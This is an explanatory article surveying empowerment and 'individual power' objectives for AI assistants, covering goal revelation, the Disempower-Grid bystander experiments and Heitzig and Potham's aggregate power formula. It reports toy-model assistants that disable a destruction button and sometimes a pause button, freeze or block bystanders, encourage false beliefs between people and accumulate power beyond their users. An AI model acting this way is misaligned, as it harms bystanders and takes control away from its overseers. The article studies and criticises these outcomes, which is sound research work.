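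A commenter, JenniferRM, asked what Cannell's AI would do if she decided, after centuries of life, that she wanted to die. Cannell expected it to object, though he thought that by then she might be powerful enough for its wishes not to matter. He also argued that any AI that truly reflected people's considered wishes would try to prevent suicide. Someone else pointed out that several countries allow euthanasia. JenniferRM objected more broadly that people should not have to overpower or bargain with an AI to get something they might reasonably want. She suggested that the AI instead offer its help and wait for permission.

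A commenter in the debate described a case similar to the shuffled keys, in which an AI forces someone to sit in front of a box that encrypts whatever they do and uses the result to decide the fate of the universe. The person's actions would determine everything, but they could not choose the outcome. Cannell's post partly answers this by pointing out that some keystrokes would give you control of billions of dollars in cryptocurrency, but you have no way to work out what they are. A realistic measure should therefore count only what a person could plan to bring about. Such a measure would not count the box as empowering, but it would require a model of how people think, which brings back some of the difficulty that empowerment was meant to avoid.

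Cannell's concession about short-term wants matters most for the assistants in kitchens and cockpits, because nearly everything they help with is short-term. If they have to learn what people want in the next few minutes, empowerment can only be part of the method.

### Switching between the two methods

Du and colleagues suggest combining goal inference with empowerment but leave this for later work. Their grid of blocks allows a rough estimate of what a combination might achieve. Suppose the assistant first infers the goal from a list of two, then switches to empowerment if the person stands still for three steps. Suppose also that freeing the person after the switch takes 4.8 steps, the empowerment assistant's average when the person started in the centre.

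When the true goal was missing from the list, 55% of the trials from the centre succeeded, in an average of 3.3 steps. The other 45% would take about 11 steps instead of failing, for an overall average of 6.8. With a correct list, the average would stay at 2.57. The combination would therefore be faster than empowerment alone as long as the list included the true goal at least about half the time. It would do less well in a kitchen, because switching methods can't undo a mistake such as adding cream to the soup.

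The signal for switching cannot be the assistant's confidence. The storeroom assistant was 98.5% sure of the wrong shelf, so a rule that used empowerment only in cases of doubt would have left it in goal-inference mode. A bonus that shrinks as the assistant becomes more certain has the same problem. If the bonus were proportional to the entropy of the assistant's beliefs about the goal, it would be 1 for two equally likely shelves but only 0.11 at 98.5%. A better signal is a measure of how well any goal on the list explains the behaviour, like the one Zurek and colleagues use, but in the storeroom it would also have come too late.

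The commenter who cited the hovering copilot considered a system that widens people's options until it detects that they have decided, then helps them do what they chose. The commenter doubted that this would solve the problem. Detecting a decision also requires inferring a goal, since a descending pilot may be landing or only avoiding a gust. The assistant could instead let people announce their decision. Many goals are hard to put into words, but a pilot could signal a landing by pressing a button.

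### Counting goals that a person can reach

Another remedy is to measure whether people can get the things they might want, rather than how many things they can affect. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues build on a measure of this kind from Jobst Heitzig and Ram Potham, called individual power:

power = log2 Σ_g C(s, g)^ζ

Here C(s, g) is the probability that the person would reach goal g from state s if they tried. C can also be lowered for goals that take longer to reach. The assistant needs a list of possible goals but doesn't have to guess which one the person has. The exponent ζ (zeta) sets how much reliability counts. With ζ = 1, a 50% chance at each of four goals scores 1 bit, the same as certain success at two goals and none at the other two. With ζ = 2, the four uncertain goals score 0 bits, while the two certain ones still score 1 bit. Heitzig and Potham require ζ to be greater than 1 so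 that reliable success is worth more.

This measure handles the shuffled keys, because a user who can no longer go anywhere they want has no power. It also handles the choice between seven useless switches and access to four goals. With the switches, the person can flip one or do nothing at each of three steps, which allows 8³ = 512 different sequences, or 9 bits of empowerment. With the goals, they can reach any of the four at any of the three steps, or none of them, which gives 13 possibilities, or 3.70 bits. Empowerment is therefore more than 5 bits higher with the switches, although the person's power is 2 bits with the goals and minus infinity with the switches.

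A copilot that refused ever to land would score badly on this measure, since the pilot would have no chance of reaching any landing site. But a copilot that added up the score over time could gain by delaying the landing, because a pilot in the air may be able to reach ten sites and a landed pilot only one. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues compare assistants at a single moment, and note that adding up scores over time could change the ranking.

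### How much events reveal about a goal

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues connect individual power to empowerment through a quantity they call goal revelation:

Rev = I(G; ξ | s)

G is the person's goal and ξ (xi) is the sequence of states that follows. Goal revelation is thus how many bits someone would learn about the goal, on average, by watching what happens. With four equally likely goals, it can be at most 2 bits. The paper's main result is a chain of inequalities:

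B ≤ Rev ≤ I(A → ξ | s) ≤ E(s)

On the right, E(s) is the person's empowerment when each action can depend on what has happened so far. The next term, directed information, is how much information the person's actual actions give about the states that follow, summed over the steps. It cannot exceed empowerment, which is its maximum over all possible ways of acting. Goal revelation cannot exceed directed information because the assistant does not know the goal, so the goal can influence events only through the person's actions.

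The left-hand term, B, comes from individual power. Imagine an observer who guesses that people wanted whichever goal they reached. If people usually get what they want, the guess is usually right, and events must therefore carry a good deal of information about goals. A result called Fano's inequality gives the minimum amount. With ζ = 1 and no penalty for delay, it is

B = log2 N − h(e) − e × log2(N − 1)

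N is the number of goals, e is the average chance of failure, and h(e) is the entropy of an event with probability e. The formula assumes that the goals are equally likely and that no course of events satisfies two of them. If people do no better than chance, B is set to 0. For four goals, it gives these values:

| Average chance of success | Least possible goal revelation in bits |
|---|---|
| 100% | 2 |
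| 90% | 1.37 |
| 81% | 1.00 |
| 50% | 0.21 |
| 25% | 0 |

Since B can never be larger than empowerment, the table also shows that someone with 1 bit of empowerment cannot reach four such goals more than about 81% of the time on average. So people need some empowerment to get what they want, but the chain doesn't imply that they will get it if they have more. The person with seven switches has 9 bits of empowerment but cannot pursue their goal, so their behaviour reveals nothing about it.

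High goal revelation doesn't guarantee that a device helps its user either. Suppose a device has two possible goals and delivers the one the user wants in 90% of attempts, while the other 10% fail in a way that doesn't depend on the goal. Watching the device reveals 0.9 bits about the user's goal. If someone swaps the controls, the device delivers the wrong goal 90% of the time, but anyone who knows about the swap can still infer what the user wanted. Goal revelation stays at 0.9 bits, while B falls from 0.53 to 0 and the user never succeeds.

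When people's behaviour reveals little about their goals, they have not necessarily lost anything. If a hundred different goals lead to only two kinds of behaviour, watching someone can reveal at most 1 bit of information about their goal. For example, someone who fills the kettle may want tea, coffee or a hot-water bottle, and can have any of them.

In Ruiz-Serra and colleagues' 1,000 random environments, the state with the most goal revelation was also the state with the most empowerment in 57.8% of cases, and the state with the highest B in 41.8%. The disagreements were usually small, since the state with the highest B ranked on average above 96% of the others for revelation. But every outcome was a possible goal and nobody had shuffled the controls, so the environments excluded both of the problems that can make the measures disagree most. The results come from simulations and proofs,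 not tests on people. According to the paper's statement on AI tools, Claude drafted the text and carried out the derivations under an author's direction, though the small cases are easy to check by hand.

### Monitoring an assistant in use

The paper also gives a minimum for goal revelation that a company could estimate from records of people using its product:

Rev ≥ p × log2(p / q) + (1 − p) × log2((1 − p) / (1 − q))

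Here p is how often people reach the goal they are pursuing, and q is the chance that a session satisfies a goal picked at random from the list. This version allows goals to overlap. If there are ten goals and the average session satisfies two of them, q is 0.2. If people succeed 80% of the time, the minimum is 1.2 bits. If an update to the assistant reduces their success rate to 50%, the minimum falls to 0.32 bits.

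The number can mislead on its own. If people never achieved their goal, but their sessions still satisfied two other goals on average, the minimum would also be 0.32 bits, because consistent failure is informative too. A company would also have to track p, which requires knowing what people were trying to do, for example by asking some of them. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues recommend the formula only for monitoring, because using the result to reward a system would corrupt the measurement.

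They do not claim that individual power, goal revelation or empowerment is a safe objective by itself. Individual power depends on the list of goals, and an assistant that could influence the list might fill it with goals that are easy to provide. Even a list the assistant has not influenced can be incomplete. If the storeroom assistant's list contains only shelves A and B, maximizing the worker's power over those two gives it no reason to keep the way to C open. Maximizing empowerment does give it a reason, because C is one more place the worker can reach.

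## When help for one person costs another

Empowerment gives an assistant a reason to keep the way to shelf C open, but only for the person it serves. Suppose the assistant serves one of two workers in a storeroom. Its user is trapped in a corner by boxes, and the assistant clears a way out by pushing a box into the aisle where the other worker is standing. The user can now go anywhere, but the other worker, who could reach every shelf before, can't leave the aisle. The assistant has no reason to pull the box back, because its user has nothing more to gain.

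The second worker is a bystander, someone who shares the surroundings but whom the assistant does not serve. *When Empowerment Disempowers* (Yang, Cakmak and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) introduced Disempower-Grid, an open-source set of small grid worlds for studying what happens to bystanders. The paper first appeared in November 2025, and a 2026 revision has new experiments and somewhat different conclusions.

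### Worse off than with which assistant?

In the revision, an assistant disempowers a bystander if

E_B(this assistant) < E_B(reference assistant)

E_B is the bystander's effective empowerment, the control they have through their actual behavior. The reference might be an assistant that does nothing or one that moves at random.

Whether an assistant counts as harming a bystander can depend on which assistant it is compared with. Suppose a box shuts the bystander in from the start, and the assistant frees its user but ignores the bystander. The bystander is no worse off than with an assistant that does nothing, but is worse off than with one that moves at random, which will sometimes knock the box aside. An idle assistant is closer to the unassisted baseline used for the person being helped, but the two aren't quite the same, because a robot standing still in a hallway also blocks it.

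The revision includes a theorem about when this kind of harm occurs. An assistant disempowers a bystander when it chooses actions that help the user but harm the bystander so often that the harm outweighs the bystander's gains from the assistant's other actions. Suppose the harmful actions reduce the bystander's empowerment by 0.6 bits on average and the others increase it by 0.1 bits. The bystander then loses overall if the assistant chooses a harmful action more than one time in seven. The theorem mostly adds up gains and losses, and it doesn't predict how often an assistant in a real home would have the chance to take harmful actions.

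Earlier work on the side effects of AI systems often measured which states remain reachable after an agent has acted. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, point out that such measures are defined from the agent's perspective and do not measure what people can do. If only the storeroom assistant can pull the box back out of the aisle, a clear aisle still counts as reachable, even though people cannot clear it themselves. Conversely, pushing a box into a corner where nobody can retrieve it makes many arrangements of the room unreachable, but this may not matter to anyone.

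### Four hundred small rooms

For the main experiment in the revision, a program generated 400 layouts on a 5 × 5 grid. It scattered walls at random, started the user in a spot with few ways out, and surrounded the user with boxes. It placed the remaining boxes away from the bystander's shortest path and kept only layouts in which the bystander, unlike the person in Du and colleagues' grid, could reach their goal alone at the start.

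The user and the bystander were both route-planning programs. Each earned a reward for reaching its own goal, whatever happened to the other, so they did not have to compete. The assistant learned by trial and error, in episodes of 50 steps.

Disempower-Grid has four levels of assistant ability. The weakest assistant has a body and can push an adjacent box. The next can also pull one. The third has no body and can move any box on the grid into a free neighbouring cell. The last can also freeze the bystander for four steps at a time.

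The researchers trained one assistant to maximize the user's empowerment and another to make the user more likely to reach their goal, an objective labelled goal inference. According to the appendix, the second assistant observes the user's goal, so wrong inferences about the user probably don't explain the harm it did. Neither assistant had information about what the bystander wanted.

With the power to freeze, the goal-inference assistant disempowered the bystander in 96% of layouts and the empowerment assistant did so in 27%. These were the highest and lowest rates among the experiment's eight combinations of ability and objective. For the two weaker assistants, the rates did not differ significantly between objectives.

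The lowest rate thus belongs to an assistant with the greatest ability, so more ability does not always mean more harm. An assistant without a body can't stand in anyone's way, and it can move a box back from anywhere on the grid. The 96% is probably so high because freezing a bystander keeps them out of the user's path and has no downside for an assistant whose only goal is the user's arrival.

These percentages are useful mainly for comparing assistants with each other. They don't estimate the chance that a household robot will harm a visitor, because every layout began with a trapped user, and two people and a robot are bound to meet on a grid of 25 cells, some of them walls.

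How the researchers estimate empowerment also matters. For each first move a person could make, the published algorithm simulates many continuations in which everyone moves at random, then calculates how much information the first move gives about where the person ends up. Suppose a bystander can step in four directions or stay put, and the algorithm looks one step ahead. In a hallway open at both ends, their empowerment is 1.37 bits. A box at one end reduces it to 0.72 bits, and if they are frozen or shut in completely, it is zero.

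That estimate assumes random behaviour, while the definition refers to how people actually behave. A bystander walking straight to their goal may lose control over cells they were never going to visit, and the algorithm will still count the loss. It may also give little weight to a brief delay on the way to the goal.

### Four ways to lose control

The revision describes four ways assistants disempowered bystanders. These explain what happened in particular layouts, but they are still hypotheses about what caused the overall rates.

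In some layouts the assistant occupied the bystander's goal cell, which it had no reason to avoid because it had no information about the bystander's goal. The block in Du and colleagues' grid also covered a goal, but here the assistant is not trying to help the person it obstructs, so it will not learn to move from anything the bystander does.

Other assistants rearranged the boxes to open a way out for the user, but left a bottleneck that only one person could pass through at a time. In the first version's main example, the assistant pushed a box to the right and blocked the bystander's way out of a hallway. It could have helped its user just as much by stepping aside without pushing the box.

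An assistant can also free the user, whose options it is trying to increase, but leave the bystander trapped. Whether this counts as harm or only as a failure to help depends on the reference assistant, as with the box in the storeroom.

Freezing the bystander is the most direct method. In an example layout from the first version, the assistant did this more and more often as training went on, although its only objective was to empower the user. As the freezing increased, the user had more control and the bystander had less. One plausible reason is that a moving bystander makes the results of the user's moves less predictable.

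Giving the assistant less power may not protect bystanders. The first version compared an assistant that could push and pull boxes with one that could only push them. The push-only assistant helped its user less but disempowered the bystander to a similar degree. It also could not undo a bad push, so a limit meant to make the assistant safer may have made some of its mistakes permanent.

### Counting the bystander too

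A simple remedy is to have the assistant maximize the sum of both people's empowerment. Tessa van der Heiden and colleagues proposed this joint objective in 2020 to help artificial agents coordinate. Yang and colleagues tested it in 110 further layouts, which they made by moving the keys and goals in one layout. An assistant that served only the user disempowered the bystander in 106 of them.

Disempowerment occurred in 96% of the 110 layouts, but these were made differently from the layouts behind the main experiment's rates. All 110 had the same walls, boxes and starting positions, copied from an example that the researchers had designed by hand and in which they had already seen disempowerment. Every layout therefore had a narrow hallway that the assistant could block, except in four cases where the goal was in the hallway itself and the assistant could not push the box in. These results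 show that changing people's goals hardly matters once a room has such a bottleneck. The estimate of how often an assistant causes harm in rooms not chosen for that purpose comes from the 400 random layouts.

The two experiments also counted disempowerment differently. In the 110 layouts, it meant that the user's empowerment rose and the bystander's fell between the first five rounds of training and the last five. The baseline was therefore in effect the same assistant before it had learned much.

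The joint objective protected bystanders fairly well. The paper reports that this objective raised the bystander's empowerment in 52% of the 106 layouts and made no significant difference in the other 48%. The first version's appendix lists 51 layouts with an increase and 55 without, which would reverse the two percentages. Where empowerment increased, it was only about 2% higher than with a random assistant, so the joint objective mostly prevented harm and did little to help the bystander.

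Users earned significantly less reward with the joint assistant than with an assistant that served only the user, while bystanders earned significantly more (p < 0.001 for both). In the original hand-designed layout, both people still did better with the joint assistant than with a random one.

In that layout, some of the user's loss looks avoidable, since the assistant could have helped without pushing the box. A rule that used the bystander's interests only to break ties would have been enough. The joint objective goes further by rewarding any action that gives one person more than it takes from the other, whichever of them gains. For example, if the user's empowerment rises from 2 bits to 3.5 while the bystander's falls from 1 bit to 0, the sum rises by half a bit even though the assistant has left the bystander with no choice.

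Yang and colleagues also doubt that the joint objective would work with many bystanders, because the assistant would have to know what each of them can do. A robot might learn this in a family kitchen, but that would be harder in a hospital corridor, where it would meet new people all day.

### What changed in the revision

The group's earliest and most hopeful account was a conference abstract, *When Empowerment Disempowers in Multi-Agent Assistance* (Yang, Cakmak and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025). The group was considering caregiving, where an assistant might support a patient's independence while relatives and nurses share the room, and announced extensions of empowerment that help one person "without harming another". By November 2025, the group was reporting that the joint objective protects the bystander at the user's expense. The revision moves that result to the appendix and adds that some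 people might prefer an assistant that gives up some of its user's reward to protect others, but leaves open whether they should.

The first version presented its results as a challenge to the idea that objectives that ignore people's goals are safer than objectives that depend on them. But it tested only objectives that ignore goals, all four of them based on the user's empowerment or choice. The revision's larger change was to add a comparison with objectives that depend on goals. In the most extreme case, the comparison favours empowerment by 69 percentage points, but for weaker assistants there was no clear difference.

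The first version's narrower claim still holds: an objective that looks harmless when only one person is present can harm somebody else when there are two. The revision suggests that the harm comes from serving one person at a time, whichever method the assistant uses. It also replaces hand-designed examples with random layouts and supplies the theorem that the first version left for future work.

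### Combining several people's power

Heitzig and Potham go further than adding a bystander to the objective. Their August 2026 proposal drops the distinction between user and bystander and treats everyone alike. They start from individual power, the measure of reachable goals from the previous section, and combine the power of everyone present:

P = −log2 Σ_h 2^(−α × I_h)

I_h is the power of person h in bits. The number α (ξ in the paper) is greater than 0 and sets how strongly the formula favours people with little power. With one person and α = 1, P is that person's power.

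The table compares this formula, with α = 1, with a plain sum for two people:

| Power of the two people, in bits | Sum | Combined power P |
|---|---|---|
| 2 and 2 | 4 | 1.00 |
| 3 and 1 | 4 | 0.68 |
| 4 and 0 | 4 | −0.09 |
| 10 and 0 | 10 | −0.001 |

The first three rows have the same sum, and the last row has the highest. With the new formula, the equal split scores best, and P can't rise above 0 while one person has no power, however much the other has.

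Heitzig and Potham derive the formula from a list of requirements, many from welfare economics. For example, it must not matter who is who, moving power from a stronger person to a weaker one must count as an improvement, and adding a person with unlimited power must change nothing. These requirements determine the formula's form, but the designer still has to choose α.

Suppose the trapped worker in the storeroom has 0 bits and the other worker has 3. If the assistant pushes the box into the aisle, their values swap and P stays at −0.17. If it moves the box somewhere harmless, both have 3 bits and P rises to 2. But if the only way to free the trapped worker would leave the other with 1 bit, P would rise from −0.17 to 0.68, so the assistant would have reason to do it. The objective therefore allows some harm to a bystander when someone else is much worse off.

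*Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025), an earlier paper by the same researchers, illustrates the exchange rates when α is 1. If a person with many options loses one, the assistant can make up for it by giving two more to another person who has equally many, or five more to someone who has twice as many.

### How safe is a person's last choice?

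The formula gives special protection to people who are about to lose their last choice. Suppose everyone has 1 bit of power, a choice between two goals. Heitzig and Potham prove that reducing one person to 0 bits cannot be offset by any gain to k other people, as long as

k ≤ 2^α − 1

With α = 1, this protects a person against the interests of one other person, but not two. If two others each go from 1 bit to more than 2 bits (more than four goals they can reach for certain), P rises even though the first person has lost their only choice.

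With α = 2 the guarantee holds against three others, and with α = 3 against seven. To protect one resident against 1,000 neighbours who each have 1 bit, α would have to be about 10. At that setting the formula gives almost no weight to anyone except the people with the least power, and an assistant would pass up large benefits for many people to give the worst-off person a slight one. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that their aversion to inequality may seem extreme, and defend it with the idea that people have certain minimal rights. But a right would normally hold however many others stood to gain, whereas the guarantee covers only a fixed number of other people. The 2025 paper listed "not disempower humans (by definition)" among the expected behaviours. The 2026 paper rightly drops that item, since the total can rise while one person's power falls.

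The full objective also adds up power over time in a similar way, so a period in which people have very little power weighs heavily even if they have plenty later. It gives less weight to the distant future and penalizes uncertainty. The assistant does not always take the action with the best score, in case the measure has missed something important about power. If one action scores a bit higher than another, the assistant is, for instance, only 32 times more likely to choose it.

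### What such an assistant would probably do

Heitzig and Potham worked out the assistant's behaviour in a few toy situations. One prediction is that it will not offer people too many options. A person who sometimes chooses wrongly makes more mistakes with a longer menu, and the best length comes out at about

(e^β − 1) / (ζ − 1)

Here β measures how reliably the person picks what they want, and ζ is the previous section's weight on reliability. With ζ = 2, the assistant would offer about 6 options to someone with β = 2 and about 19 to someone with β = 3. An assistant that maximized ordinary empowerment would keep adding options.

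The assistant will also sometimes ask for confirmation. Suppose a person gives the wrong command 10% of the time, and each step of delay reduces the value of the outcome by 1%. If the assistant obeys at once, the person's score for getting what they want is 0.89. Asking for confirmation once raises the score to 0.96, and asking a second time lowers it slightly. The assistant would also make binding promises about how it will respond to commands, because people can plan better when they know what it will do.

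In the toy model, the assistant usually disables a button that would destroy it, because people would then lose its help permanently. It normally leaves a pause button working, but not always. In one numerical example, a person has 100 bits of power with the assistant's help and 90 without it. The assistant keeps the pause button enabled only if it expects the person to press it less than about one time in eleven. It would therefore disable the button for someone who wants to pause it more often, even though that person may well have a good reason.

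Heitzig and Potham give arguments but no full analysis for situations with several people. They expect the assistant to divide resources equally in most cases, though it might concentrate them if small shares were nearly useless, as when there is only enough wood for one boat. They also expect the assistant to follow social norms that help people reach their goals, and to be even more reluctant to give someone the means to hurt others than the means to hurt themselves.

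They also expect the assistant to behave in some ways that many people would object to. Two neighbours might both do better if each wrongly believed that the other was sure to cooperate, and the assistant could gain by encouraging that belief. One possible remedy is to penalize the assistant for any gap between what people expect of each other and what they do. The assistant might also gain more power than the people it serves, for example by making discoveries that only it can understand.

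### Untested with more than one person

The 2026 paper leaves experiments to a companion paper. The 2025 paper has one, in a small grid with one robot and one simulated person behind a locked door. In all five training runs, the robot fetched the key, opened the door and moved out of the way, without knowing where the person wanted to go. That is a good result for the measure of individual power. But with only one person, the experiment did not have to combine power across people, so it did not test the part of the proposal meant to protect bystanders. Disempower-Grid would be a natural place to test that part, since an assistant there has to weigh two people's options against each other.

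An assistant that uses this objective also needs a model of how everyone nearby behaves for each goal they might have, which is at least as demanding as the knowledge the joint objective requires. Errors in that model could make the assistant unfair. Suppose the list of possible goals has tea and coffee as separate goals for one person but only "a hot drink" for another. If both can have whatever they like, the first appears to have 1 bit more power, and the assistant will favour the second although neither is worse off. Heitzig and Potham recognize that dividing some goals more finely than others can distort the measure, and suggest building the list automatically from the possible states of the world. That makes the list less arbitrary, but the measure then depends on how finely the model describes each person's surroundings.

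Someone who buys an assistant may also not want it to give a stranger's options the same weight as their own. The 2026 paper's appendix sketches a compromise: the assistant helps its current user, perhaps by inferring their goal, but may not take actions expected to reduce everyone's combined power in the long run. This would allow ordinary help but rule out pushing the box into the aisle if that left the two workers with less combined power. It would still allow a push that only swapped how much power each worker had.
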